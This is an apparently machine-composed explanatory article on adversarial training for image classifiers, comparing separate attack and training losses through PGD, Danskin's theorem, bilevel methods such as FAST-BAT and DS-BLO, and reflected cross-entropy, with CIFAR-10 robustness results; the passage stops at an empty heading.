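# Separate losses for the attack and for the weights in adversarial training

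## What are the two losses in adversarial training, and how is robustness measured?

Adversarial training trains neural networks to withstand small, deliberate changes to their inputs. The problem became widely known after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that a hardly perceptible change to an image could make a network misclassify it. They found such changes by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example, and the procedure that produces it is called an attack.

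Adversarial training runs an attack inside the training process. For each training image, the attack searches for a small change that raises a loss, which is a measure of error. The optimiser then adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss on the changed image. These two losses can be different functions, although most published methods use the same one for both.

### Which changes the attack may make

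An attack without limits could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a ship, and no classifier should resist that. The usual limit is a bound on the perturbation $\delta$, the array of numbers that the attack adds to the image $x$:

$$S = \{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon,\ \ x+\delta \in [0,1]^d\}$$

Here $\|\delta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single pixel value, $d$ is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps the result a valid image. Most experiments use CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, with $\epsilon = 8/255$. Image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this bound lets a value of 100 become anything from 92 to 108. The attack may change all 3,072 values at once. Some experiments instead bound the Euclidean length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, often by 128/255.

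The set $S$ is a rough stand-in for the changes that a person would not notice. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) left richer notions of visual similarity to future research, and most later methods start from their formulation. Robustness to one kind of change carries over only partly to others. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) pointed out that training only on $\ell_\infty$ perturbations gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

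### The training loop

Let $f_\theta(x)$ be the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$, and let $y$ be the correct class. Each pass of the training loop first chooses a perturbation of $x$ to maximise the attack loss $L_{\text{attack}}$, then updates $\theta$ to minimise the training loss $L_{\text{train}}$.

1. With the weights fixed, the attack searches for
$$\hat\delta \approx \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L_{\text{attack}}(f_\theta(x+\delta), y).$$
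2. With the perturbation fixed, the optimiser updates the weights, where $\eta$ is the learning rate:
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(x+\hat\delta), y).$$

The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2024) presents its general algorithm in this form, with one slot for the attack's loss and another for the trained model's loss. The usual implementation simplifies the second step by treating $\hat\delta$ as a constant, although different weights would have led the attack to a different perturbation. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin et al., 2020) explains that this means not differentiating through the attack.

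The formulation of Mądry and colleagues is the case in which both slots hold the same function $L$. The two steps then become an approximate method for solving one min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y)\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. This form is attractive because a good solution comes with a guarantee. If the worst loss in $S$ is close to zero for nearly every image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on those images. The guarantee requires the true inner maximum, but Gowal and colleagues note that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Practical methods therefore approximate the maximum.

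### Projected gradient descent

The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random point $\delta^{(0)}$ in $S$ and repeats the update

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta L_{\text{attack}}(f_\theta(x+\delta^{(k)}), y)\big)\Big).$$

The gradient gives, for every pixel value, the direction that raises the attack loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi_S$ then returns the perturbation to the allowed set, which for the $\ell_\infty$ bound means clipping. Suppose the attack has already raised a pixel value by 7 units out of the permitted 8 and takes a further upward step of 2. The total of 9 exceeds the bound, and the projection cuts it back to 8. (The name speaks of descent because the procedure is gradient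 descent on the negative of the loss.)

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2 units each. Gowal and colleagues used ten steps of the same size (PGD-10) and saw no significant improvement from taking more. The relative of PGD that needs the least computation is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ from the original image. The number of steps largely determines how long training takes, since each step needs its own gradient computation. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) estimate in *Fast is better than free* that training with $N$ steps typically takes $N$ times as long as ordinary training.

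To examine how close PGD comes to the true maximum of the loss, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but their final loss values were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much better maxima. The experiment measured how well PGD maximises cross-entropy, but it does not show whether the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy also changes the predicted class.

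### The basic losses

A classifier with $K$ classes outputs $K$ scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, called logits, and predicts the class with the highest one. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The error that matters in the end is the 0-1 error, which is 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. It makes a poor target for optimisation because it is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between classes, so its gradient gives no direction. Training therefore uses a surrogate loss, a smooth function in place of the 0-1 error. The most common surrogate is cross-entropy, which depends on the probability that the network gives to the correct class:

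$$\text{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, describe such surrogates as upper bounds on the 0-1 error, so minimizing the surrogate also limits the error. For cross-entropy with base-2 logarithms, the bound holds without rescaling because a misclassified input has $p_y \le 1/2$ and therefore a loss of at least 1. With natural logarithms, the loss must first be divided by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

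The margin loss compares the correct class with its strongest rival:

$$M = \max_{i \ne y} z_i - z_y$$

The margin loss is positive exactly when the input is misclassified, ignoring ties. Carlini and Wagner proposed attack losses of this type in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), and many later papers call the margin loss the CW loss.

An example with three classes shows how these quantities change together. Suppose the first class is correct, the clean image has logits (2, 1, 0), and an attack changes them to (1, 1.5, 0).

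| Quantity | Clean image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.33, 0.55, 0.12 |
| 0-1 error | 0 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy (natural logarithm) | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Margin loss | −1 | 0.5 |

All three losses rise here, but they can rank two perturbations differently, so an attack that maximizes cross-entropy can miss an allowed perturbation that causes a misclassification.

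The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. With the clean probabilities above as $p$ and the perturbed ones as $q$, it is 0.24. Swapping them gives 0.25, because the measure is not symmetric. The formula does not include the correct label, so an attack that maximises this divergence pushes the network away from its own prediction on the clean image, whether or not that prediction was right. The widely used method TRADES builds on this attack.

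### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after an attack has altered them. Measured robust accuracy depends on the attack used. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured value is only an upper bound on the true one.

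Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD, and its measured robustness depended on the test attack. Its accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under one-step FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. Testing only with the training attack would therefore have overstated its robust accuracy by about four points. A test attack should be stronger than the training attack because training adapts the weights to the training attack's particular perturbations and weaknesses. A test attack that maximises the same loss as the training attack is also likely to miss the same perturbations, which matters when studying the choice of loss.

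In rare cases, a mathematical proof also gives a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tested one such network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their attacks left it with 93.96% accuracy, and a proof guaranteed 93.32%, so the true value lies between the two. When Gowal and colleagues reviewed provable guarantees on CIFAR-10 in 2020, the guarantees fell short of the accuracy measured with attacks. Comparisons of training methods on that dataset have relied on attacks.

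Most of these comparisons use AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built from four attacks with fixed settings. Two are forms of PGD with automatic step sizes, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a rescaled variant of the margin loss. The third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the class, and the fourth uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of 49 published models, and the drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them. A model from Mądry's group had a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack.

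Much of the overstatement comes from gradient masking, in which a model's gradients give an attack no useful direction, so gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defences at a major 2018 conference relied on a form of it. Their warning signs include one-step attacks that succeed more often than iterative ones, and gradient-free attacks that succeed more often than gradient-based ones. The adversarial training of Mądry's group showed no such signs, but variants of it can, so a new loss may appear to improve robustness when it does not. Gowal and colleagues trained a network with MART, a method that modifies the training loss, and measured 71.08% accuracy under twenty-step PGD, but stronger attacks reduced that to 60.63%.

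### Two kinds of overfitting

In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then slowly falls late in training, while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate but ended at 48.6%. Stopping early avoids this decline. With early stopping, plain PGD training also matched the published result of TRADES, which had itself relied on an early checkpoint, so a comparison between losses means little unless both methods choose their stopping point in the same way.

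Catastrophic overfitting occurs in training with one-step attacks. The network suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks, while its accuracy under the one-step attack jumps. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), the collapse came around the thirteenth pass through the data. When Wong and colleagues trained a network using FGSM with a zero starting point, it kept 85.18% clean accuracy but had 0.00% robust accuracy under a strong PGD attack. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the collapse to gradient masking that the network learns during training. The problem is still current, and *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, keeps plain FGSM training as a baseline for judging whether newer methods overcome it.

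### What counts as a better pair of losses

The wide network that Mądry's group used reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, so the gain in robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images. Robustness also takes more computing time. In the accelerated set-ups of Wong and colleagues, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% robust and 82.46% clean accuracy in 69 minutes. One-step training from a random start took only 12 minutes and had higher clean accuracy, at 85.32%, but its robust accuracy was lower, at 44.01%.

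When Gowal and colleagues trained the same baseline ten times, robust accuracy had a spread of ±0.23 points and clean accuracy ±1.20, so a gain of a few tenths of a point from a single run could be noise.

Robey and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that the attack and the weights should have different losses. To judge whether this helps in practice, we need to compare pairs of attack loss and training loss by their robust accuracy at a given clean accuracy and by the computation they require.

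## Why do most methods use one loss for both steps, and what is lost when they differ?

The use of one loss follows from the goal of adversarial training. The aim is a network that makes few mistakes on images that an attack has altered, which in terms of the 0-1 error means solving

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \mathbf{1}\{f_\theta(x+\delta) \text{ predicts a class other than } y\}\Big].$$

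The attack succeeds exactly when the 0-1 error is 1, and training succeeds exactly when it is 0, so a single function describes both aims. Robey and colleagues call this a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The 0-1 error needs a surrogate, and the simplest choice is to use the same one, usually cross-entropy, for both players. This gives the min-max problem of Mądry and colleagues.

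A suitably scaled surrogate bounds the 0-1 error for every perturbation, so its maximum over $S$ also bounds the worst 0-1 error. However, this does not guarantee that the perturbation that maximizes the surrogate changes the prediction, which is the main argument for using a different loss for the attack.

A shared loss is also convenient, because there is no second function to choose or tune. It comes with a mathematical justification for the weight update, which does not apply when the losses differ.

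### Danskin's theorem

In the min-max problem, the loss on each image is a maximum, so computing its gradient means differentiating through a maximisation. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a set of lecture slides, presents this as the central difficulty of the outer problem. A theorem that Danskin published in 1967 makes the differentiation easy under some conditions.

For a single image, write $L(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss with weights $\theta$ and perturbation $\delta$, and let

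$$\varphi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\delta)$$

be the worst-case loss. The theorem requires the set $S$ to be compact (closed and bounded), which the allowed box of perturbations is. The loss must be continuous and differentiable in $\theta$, and its gradient with respect to $\theta$ must vary continuously with both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then $\varphi$ has a slope in every direction $h$:

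$$\varphi'(\theta;h) = \max_{\delta \in S^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta)$$

where $S^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If only one perturbation $\delta^*$ attains it, the formula reduces to

$$\nabla\varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The right-hand side is the gradient at the worst perturbation with that perturbation held fixed, which is what the usual update computes.

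Suppose the weights change from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The old perturbation $\delta^*$ is still allowed, so the new worst-case loss $\varphi(\theta')$ is at least $L(\theta',\delta^*)$, and the two are equal when $\theta'=\theta$. The loss curve for the fixed perturbation therefore touches the worst-case curve from below at $\theta$, and the two have the same slope there if both are smooth.

The chain rule leads to the same result. If $\delta^*$ changes smoothly with the weights, the full derivative of the worst-case loss is

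$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\delta^*) + \Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} \nabla_\delta L(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The second term accounts for how the perturbation moves when the weights change, and it is zero for every pixel value. If the best perturbation of a pixel value lies strictly inside its bounds, the loss is at a peak there, so its derivative with respect to that value is zero. If the loss would keep rising past a bound, the value stays at that bound after a small change in the weights, so its movement is zero. This argument requires the attack to have maximised the same loss that the training differentiates.

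### Where the theorem falls short

Real networks violate the conditions. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that common components such as ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) and max-pooling (which keeps only the largest of several values) make the loss not continuously differentiable, and that PGD finds only approximate maximisers. They relied instead on experiments, in which updates with these gradients consistently reduced the adversarial loss during training.

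A more general version of the theorem handles kinks in the loss, but not approximate maximisers. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) states this version and stresses that it needs at least one truly optimal perturbation. It also gives an example in which the gradient at a non-optimal point is zero, so gradient descent stops before solving the problem. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) notes that the theorem does not strictly apply to PGD training, but that PGD training gives good robustness in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

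Latorre and colleagues (2023) raised a different objection in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*. They showed that even a weight update using the gradient at an exactly optimal perturbation can increase the worst-case loss, whatever the learning rate. Their counterexample contradicts Mądry and colleagues' corollary that any solution of the inner problem gives a descent direction.

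When several perturbations tie for the maximum loss, a gradient step on the one the attack returns can increase the worst-case loss. Suppose a model has two weights, $u$ and $v$, both currently zero, and two perturbations have losses $2u+v$ and $-u+v$. Both losses are zero, so the attack may return either perturbation. If it returns the first, whose loss has gradient $(2,1)$, a step of size $\eta$ against that gradient moves the weights to $(-2\eta,-\eta)$. The first loss falls to $-5\eta$, but the second rises to $\eta$, so the worst-case loss increases for every positive $\eta$. Lowering $v$ alone would reduce both losses.

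The maximum in Danskin's formula explains the failure. If $g$ is the gradient at one maximiser, moving in the direction $-g$ changes that maximiser's loss at the rate $-\|g\|^2$, but the worst-case loss changes at the largest rate among the tied perturbations. With an inner minimum, the formula takes the smallest rate instead, so the gradient at any single minimiser gives a direction of descent. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies attacks that alter both the input and the model, uses this fact.

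The difficulty also remains when the loss is convex in the weights, as in the two-weight example above. The gradient at one maximiser is then a subgradient of the worst-case loss, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains. A subgradient is the slope of a straight line or plane that touches a convex function from below, and a step against it can still raise the function. One maximiser is enough where the worst-case loss has a gradient. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020), which concerns image generators trained against a second network, explicitly assumes that this gradient exists, because Danskin's theorem in general provides only directional slopes.

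Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi) as a remedy. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes DDi as collecting several adversarial examples for the same input and finding the best weighted average of their gradients. In the example above, a weight of one third on $(2,1)$ and two thirds on $(-1,1)$ gives $(0,1)$, and a step against that vector lowers both losses. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues found that, compared with PGD, DDi increased robustness faster early in training and made training more stable. But PGD still did better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of a network's internal values, and they report that current theory cannot explain why. Their objection therefore weakens the theoretical case for the usual update more than the practical one.

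Correct gradients would not guarantee convergence either. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved that when the attack and the classifier are chosen in turn, each as the best response to the other, the process may fail to converge even for a linear classifier in a simple statistical model. Yet the same game has a unique equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its choice, and the classifier at that equilibrium is provably robust.

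### The extra term when the losses differ

With separate losses, adversarial training becomes a bilevel problem. The attack solves its own problem, and the training objective depends on the solution:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\delta^*(\theta))\big] \quad\text{where}\quad \delta^*(\theta) = \arg\max_{\delta \in S} L_{\text{attack}}(\theta,\delta).$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, used this formulation because it allows the two objectives to differ. For a single image, the total gradient of the training loss is

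$$\frac{dL_{\text{train}}}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\delta^*) + \underbrace{\Big(\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta}\Big)^{\!\top}}_{\text{implicit gradient}} \nabla_\delta L_{\text{train}}(\theta,\delta^*).$$

The first term is the usual update with the perturbation held fixed. The second combines how the best perturbation moves when the weights change (the implicit gradient) with how that movement affects the training loss.

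With a shared loss, this second term is zero because every pixel value strictly inside its bounds is at a peak of the loss. With separate losses, those values are at a peak of the attack loss, but the training loss may still slope there. If it does, the training loss changes as the perturbation moves, and an update that ignores this movement follows the wrong gradient.

With a shared loss, the second term is zero if the perturbation is an exact maximiser, because any pixel value with a nonzero gradient is at a bound, where its implicit gradient is zero. This follows from the optimality conditions that Zhang and colleagues use, although they argue that the term generally survives because the bounds can stop the attack before the gradient of the loss reaches zero. The term can survive when the perturbation is only an approximate maximiser, as it is in practice.

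Computing the implicit gradient takes extra work. For values strictly inside their bounds, the attack's optimality condition says that $\nabla_\delta L_{\text{attack}}$ stays at zero as the weights change. Differentiating that condition gives, when no value is at a bound,

$$\frac{d\delta^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\delta\delta} L_{\text{attack}}\big)^{-1}\, \nabla^2_{\delta\theta} L_{\text{attack}}.$$

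The formula involves second derivatives and a matrix inverse. For a CIFAR-10 image and PreActResNet-18, which has about 11.2 million weights, the full matrix $d\delta^*/d\theta$ would have about 34 billion entries. Practical methods approximate the product of this matrix and a vector instead of storing the matrix.

### A toy case

A problem with one weight $t$ and one perturbation $d$ shows how ignoring the implicit gradient can lead training to the wrong answer. Let the attack loss be $-(d-t)^2/2$, so the attack always chooses $d=t$, and let the training loss be

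$$\frac{(t-1)^2}{2} + t\,d.$$

With $d$ held fixed, the derivative of the training loss with respect to $t$ is $(t-1)+d$. Substituting $d=t$ gives $2t-1$, which is zero at $t=1/2$, so the usual alternating procedure settles there, with a training loss of $0.125+0.25=0.375$.

The full derivative also counts the movement of $d$. Raising $t$ by a small amount raises $d$ by the same amount, and the training loss changes with $d$ at the rate $t$. Adding this gives

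$$\underbrace{(2t-1)}_{\text{perturbation held fixed}} + \underbrace{1\cdot t}_{\text{movement of the perturbation}} = 3t-1.$$

The true minimum is therefore at $t=1/3$, where the training loss is $0.222+0.111=0.333$. When $t$ is between $1/3$ and $1/2$, the two derivatives have opposite signs, so the usual update raises $t$ when it should lower it. More training does not help, because the usual procedure has already converged.

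By contrast, an attack that maximises the training loss itself over $-1 \le d \le 1$ gives $d=1$ for any positive $t$, and a small change in $t$ does not alter this. The derivative with $d$ held fixed is then $t$, which is also the exact derivative of the worst-case loss.

### When ignoring the term does no harm

The term also vanishes with separate losses if every pixel value of the best perturbation is firmly at a bound. A linear classifier with two classes shows this most clearly. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$ and let the score be $w^\top x$, so the prediction is correct when $y\,w^\top x$ is positive. Any sensible attack loss rises as this quantity falls. Ignoring the limits on valid pixel values, the best perturbation is

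$$\delta_i^* = -\epsilon\, y\, \text{sign}(w_i),$$

which is a corner of the allowed box whenever no weight is zero. With $w=(0.5,-0.2)$, $y=+1$ and $\epsilon=8/255$, the attack lowers the first pixel value by 8 units and raises the second by 8. If an update changes the weights to $(0.49,-0.21)$, the best perturbation stays exactly the same. It jumps only when a weight changes sign. The implicit gradient is therefore zero, and the usual update is correct for any training loss. Different attack losses also select the same corner here, so separating the losses has no effect on the attack.

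In deep networks, however, the attack loss can peak inside the box for some pixel values, and those values can move as the weights change. The size of the neglected term then depends on how many values lie inside their bounds, how far they move and how strongly the training loss responds.

The implicit gradient, which accounts for how the perturbation changes with the weights, can matter even when the sign function in PGD makes it look negligible. The sign stays constant under most small changes in the weights, so the derivative of the computed perturbation with respect to the weights is zero almost everywhere. Zhang and colleagues use this property to interpret FAST-AT, Wong and colleagues' one-step training method, as an approximate solver for a simplified bilevel problem in which the implicit gradient is zero. They add that, after these approximations, it is no longer clear whether the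 update sufficiently reduces the training objective.

Suppose the attack in the toy case rounds $t$ to the nearest hundredth and uses the result as $d$. The derivative of $d$ is then zero almost everywhere, even though $d$ still follows $t$ in small jumps. As before, the training loss is lowest near $t=1/3$, but an update that uses only the derivative moves $t$ toward $1/2$ instead.

### FAST-BAT

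Zhang and colleagues built a training method, FAST-BAT, that includes the implicit gradient. Its attack starts from a point $z$ and takes a step along the gradient itself instead of its sign, so the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights except where it meets a bound. The size of that step is $1/\lambda$. They then approximate the implicit gradient for each pixel value $i$ as

$$\frac{d\delta_i^*}{d\theta} \approx \begin{cases} \dfrac{1}{\lambda}\,\dfrac{\partial^2 L_{\text{attack}}}{\partial\theta\,\partial\delta_i} & \text{if } \delta_i^* \text{ is strictly inside its bounds,}\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \delta_i^* \text{ is at a bound.}\end{cases}$$

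The approximation leaves out the curvature of the attack loss with respect to the perturbation. Including it raised robust accuracy under a fifty-step PGD attack only from 48.83% to 49.13% and increased the time per pass through the data from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds.

The main comparison trained PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=8/255$. Zhang and colleagues averaged the results over ten runs and chose each method's stopping point by robust accuracy.

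| Training method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT (one step) | 82.39% | 41.87% | 7.7 min |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97% | 45.19% | 20.5 min |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43% | 47.05% | 121.5 min |

FAST-BAT's robust accuracy was 3.3 points higher than FAST-AT's, and its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. These differences are far larger than the variation between runs. Seven-step PGD, which uses no implicit gradient, was better than FAST-BAT on both measures but took about six times as long. With a larger bound of 16/255, FAST-BAT had higher clean accuracy than seven-step PGD (68.16% against 61.55%) but was less robust under AutoAttack (18.79% against 22.99%).

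These results do not show how much the implicit gradient contributed. FAST-BAT and FAST-AT differ in both the attack and the weight update, and Zhang and colleagues report no run with FAST-BAT's attack but without the implicit gradient term. Their two-step PGD baseline reached only 41.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, so a second attack step alone does not explain the gain. This comparison does not isolate the implicit gradient either, because two-step PGD used sign steps and FAST-BAT did not.

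The choice of attack has a large effect on robust accuracy by itself. When Zhang and colleagues varied only the starting point $z$ at $\epsilon=16/255$, robust accuracy under PGD ranged from 16.5% to 27.69%. The implicit gradient was present in all of these runs.

The implicit term also had very little weight in the update. The total gradient weights both terms equally, but FAST-BAT gives them separate learning rates, $\alpha_1$ for the usual term and $\alpha_2$ for the implicit one. For $\epsilon=8/255$, $\alpha_2$ is set to about 0.5% of $\alpha_1$. A table of results for different values of $\alpha_2$ cannot separate the implicit term's effect from that of the attack step size, because three of its four robust accuracies are identical to those from a test of different step sizes, in which $\alpha_2$ changed together with the step size.

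The experiments also do not establish what happens when the losses differ. The formulation permits separate losses, but Zhang and colleagues do not name the attack loss they used. The FAST-BAT results are evidence that a bilevel method can improve on one-step training, but they are not yet evidence for separate losses.

### DS-BLO

The best perturbation also may not change smoothly with the weights. When a pixel value reaches or leaves a bound, its derivative with respect to the weights can jump, and the implicit gradient may not exist at that point. *A Doubly Stochastically Perturbed Algorithm for Linearly Constrained Bilevel Optimization* (Khanduri, Tsaknakis and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DS-BLO, which adds a small random linear term to the attack's objective. This makes the solution differentiable with probability one at any given set of weights. DS-BLO also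 evaluates the gradient at a random point between successive weight settings, which the convergence proof requires.

On CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon=8/255$, with a ResNet-18 and five runs per method, standard adversarial training reached 80.83% clean and 50.63% robust accuracy. TRADES reached 80.88% and 51.34%, and the best DS-BLO setting reached 81.11% and 51.79%.

DS-BLO gains 1.2 points of robust accuracy over standard training but less than half a point over TRADES, and the gain over TRADES depends on the amount of random noise. One of the other two noise settings gave 50.86%, below TRADES. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the best DS-BLO setting was slightly more robust than TRADES at $\epsilon=8/255$ (28.83% against 28.49%) but less robust at $16/255$ (15.46% against 16.68%).

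Khanduri and colleagues use notation that allows two different losses, but in the main text they do not specify the losses used for image classification or the attack used for testing. They compare DS-BLO with other bilevel methods, all of which include an implicit gradient, and with standard methods that also differ in other ways. No run removes only the implicit gradient. The convergence guarantee requires the attack's objective to be strongly convex when written as a minimisation, so that it has a single solution. The loss of a deep network does not generally meet that condition.

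### LeGo-BiO

FAST-BAT and DS-BLO need the derivatives of the attack loss. In *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026) consider a defender who sees only the perturbations that an attack returns. To estimate how the perturbation responds to a weight, their method, LeGo-BiO, changes that weight, runs the attack again and divides the change in the perturbation by the change in the weight. It then combines this estimate with the known gradient of the training loss.

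PreActResNet-18 models were trained on CIFAR-10 with $\epsilon=10/255$ and tested with fifty-step PGD from ten random starts. LeGo-BiO had the highest clean accuracy at 77.18%, compared with 76.04% for FAST-BAT and 73.34% for FAST-AT. FAST-BAT was slightly more robust, with 39.84% robust accuracy compared with 39.08% for LeGo-BiO and 32.56% for FAST-AT.

In this experiment both losses were cross-entropy. With an exact attack, the extra term would be zero wherever the perturbation changes smoothly with the weights, so any benefit from estimating it would have to come from the attack being approximate. The comparison does not isolate such a benefit, because Qiu and colleagues report no version without the implicit gradient and the methods used different learning rates. FAST-AT used a constant 0.1, FAST-BAT a constant 0.05, and LeGo-BiO a cycle between 0 and 2.0.

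The amount of computation is another obstacle. One full update runs the attack once for each weight and once more for the starting point, or more than 11 million times for this network. Qiu and colleagues say that the full procedure suits problems with a moderate number of parameters, and they suggest sampling a small subset of weights for large networks. They leave the analysis of that variant to future work, and in describing the CIFAR-10 experiment they do not say how many weights they varied per update.

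## When does maximising cross-entropy fail to find a misclassification?

An attack can find the exact maximum of cross-entropy and still return an image that the network classifies correctly, even though another allowed perturbation would have changed the prediction. Robey and colleagues trace this failure to cross-entropy being an upper bound on the 0-1 error, as do Mianjy and Arora in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (2023). An attack can also fail for a separate reason, which is that the gradient of cross-entropy can shrink to zero on images that the network classifies confidently. Changing the scale of the logits eases one of these failures but worsens the other.

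### Upper bounds for training, lower bounds for attacks

Training minimises its loss, so an upper bound on the 0-1 error, such as cross-entropy divided by $\ln 2$, is a suitable loss for it. When this bound falls below 1 on an image, the model must classify that image correctly.

An attack that maximises an upper bound on the 0-1 error can fail because the bound can increase while the error stays at 0. A lower bound suits an attack better, since any positive value guarantees that the error is 1. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attack should maximise a lower bound, while the weights should be trained to minimise an upper bound. Only the 0-1 error itself is both an upper and a lower bound, and it has no useful gradient, so in practice the attack and the weights need different losses.

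Robey and colleagues also argue that training on perturbations from a misdirected attack need not improve robustness at all, and they connect this to robust overfitting. The first claim is too strong for an attack that finds the exact maximum, because if an image's highest cross-entropy under the allowed perturbations is below $\ln 2$, none of them can fool the network.

### Reflected cross-entropy

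Mianjy and Arora study two classes, with a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$ and a network that outputs a single score $f(x)$. The signed score $s = y f(x)$ is positive when the prediction is correct. Cross-entropy and its reflected version are

$$\ell(s) = \log(1+e^{-s}), \qquad \ell^-(s) = -\ell(-s) = -\log(1+e^{s}).$$

| Signed score $s$ | 0-1 error | Cross-entropy | Reflected cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
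| 4 | 0 | 0.02 | −4.02 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.13 | −2.13 |
| 0 | jumps | 0.69 | −0.69 |
| −2 | 1 | 2.13 | −0.13 |
| −4 | 1 | 4.02 | −0.02 |

In Mianjy and Arora's method, the attack maximises a reflected loss, while the weights still minimise ordinary cross-entropy. The reflected loss is the cross-entropy curve rotated 180 degrees about the origin. Where the network is confidently right, cross-entropy is nearly flat but the reflected loss is steep. As the network becomes confidently wrong, cross-entropy climbs almost in a straight line and the reflected loss levels off just below zero.

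The reflected loss is useful to an attack because of the order in which it ranks perturbations. With two classes, every misclassified input has a reflected loss above −0.69 and every correctly classified input has one below it, so the maximiser is a misclassification whenever one exists. The reflected loss is also a lower bound on the 0-1 error, but this does not explain its usefulness, because the loss is always negative and only a positive lower bound would force the error to be 1. The constant −1 is also a lower bound, and maximising it does not help find a misclassification.

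The margin loss has the same property for any number of classes, since it is positive when the input is misclassified and negative when it is classified correctly. It is not a lower bound on the 0-1 error, because it can exceed 1. Robey and colleagues prove that exactly maximising it finds a misclassification if the allowed set contains one, and they build their best-targeted attack (BETA) on this result.

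### How far the ambiguity reaches

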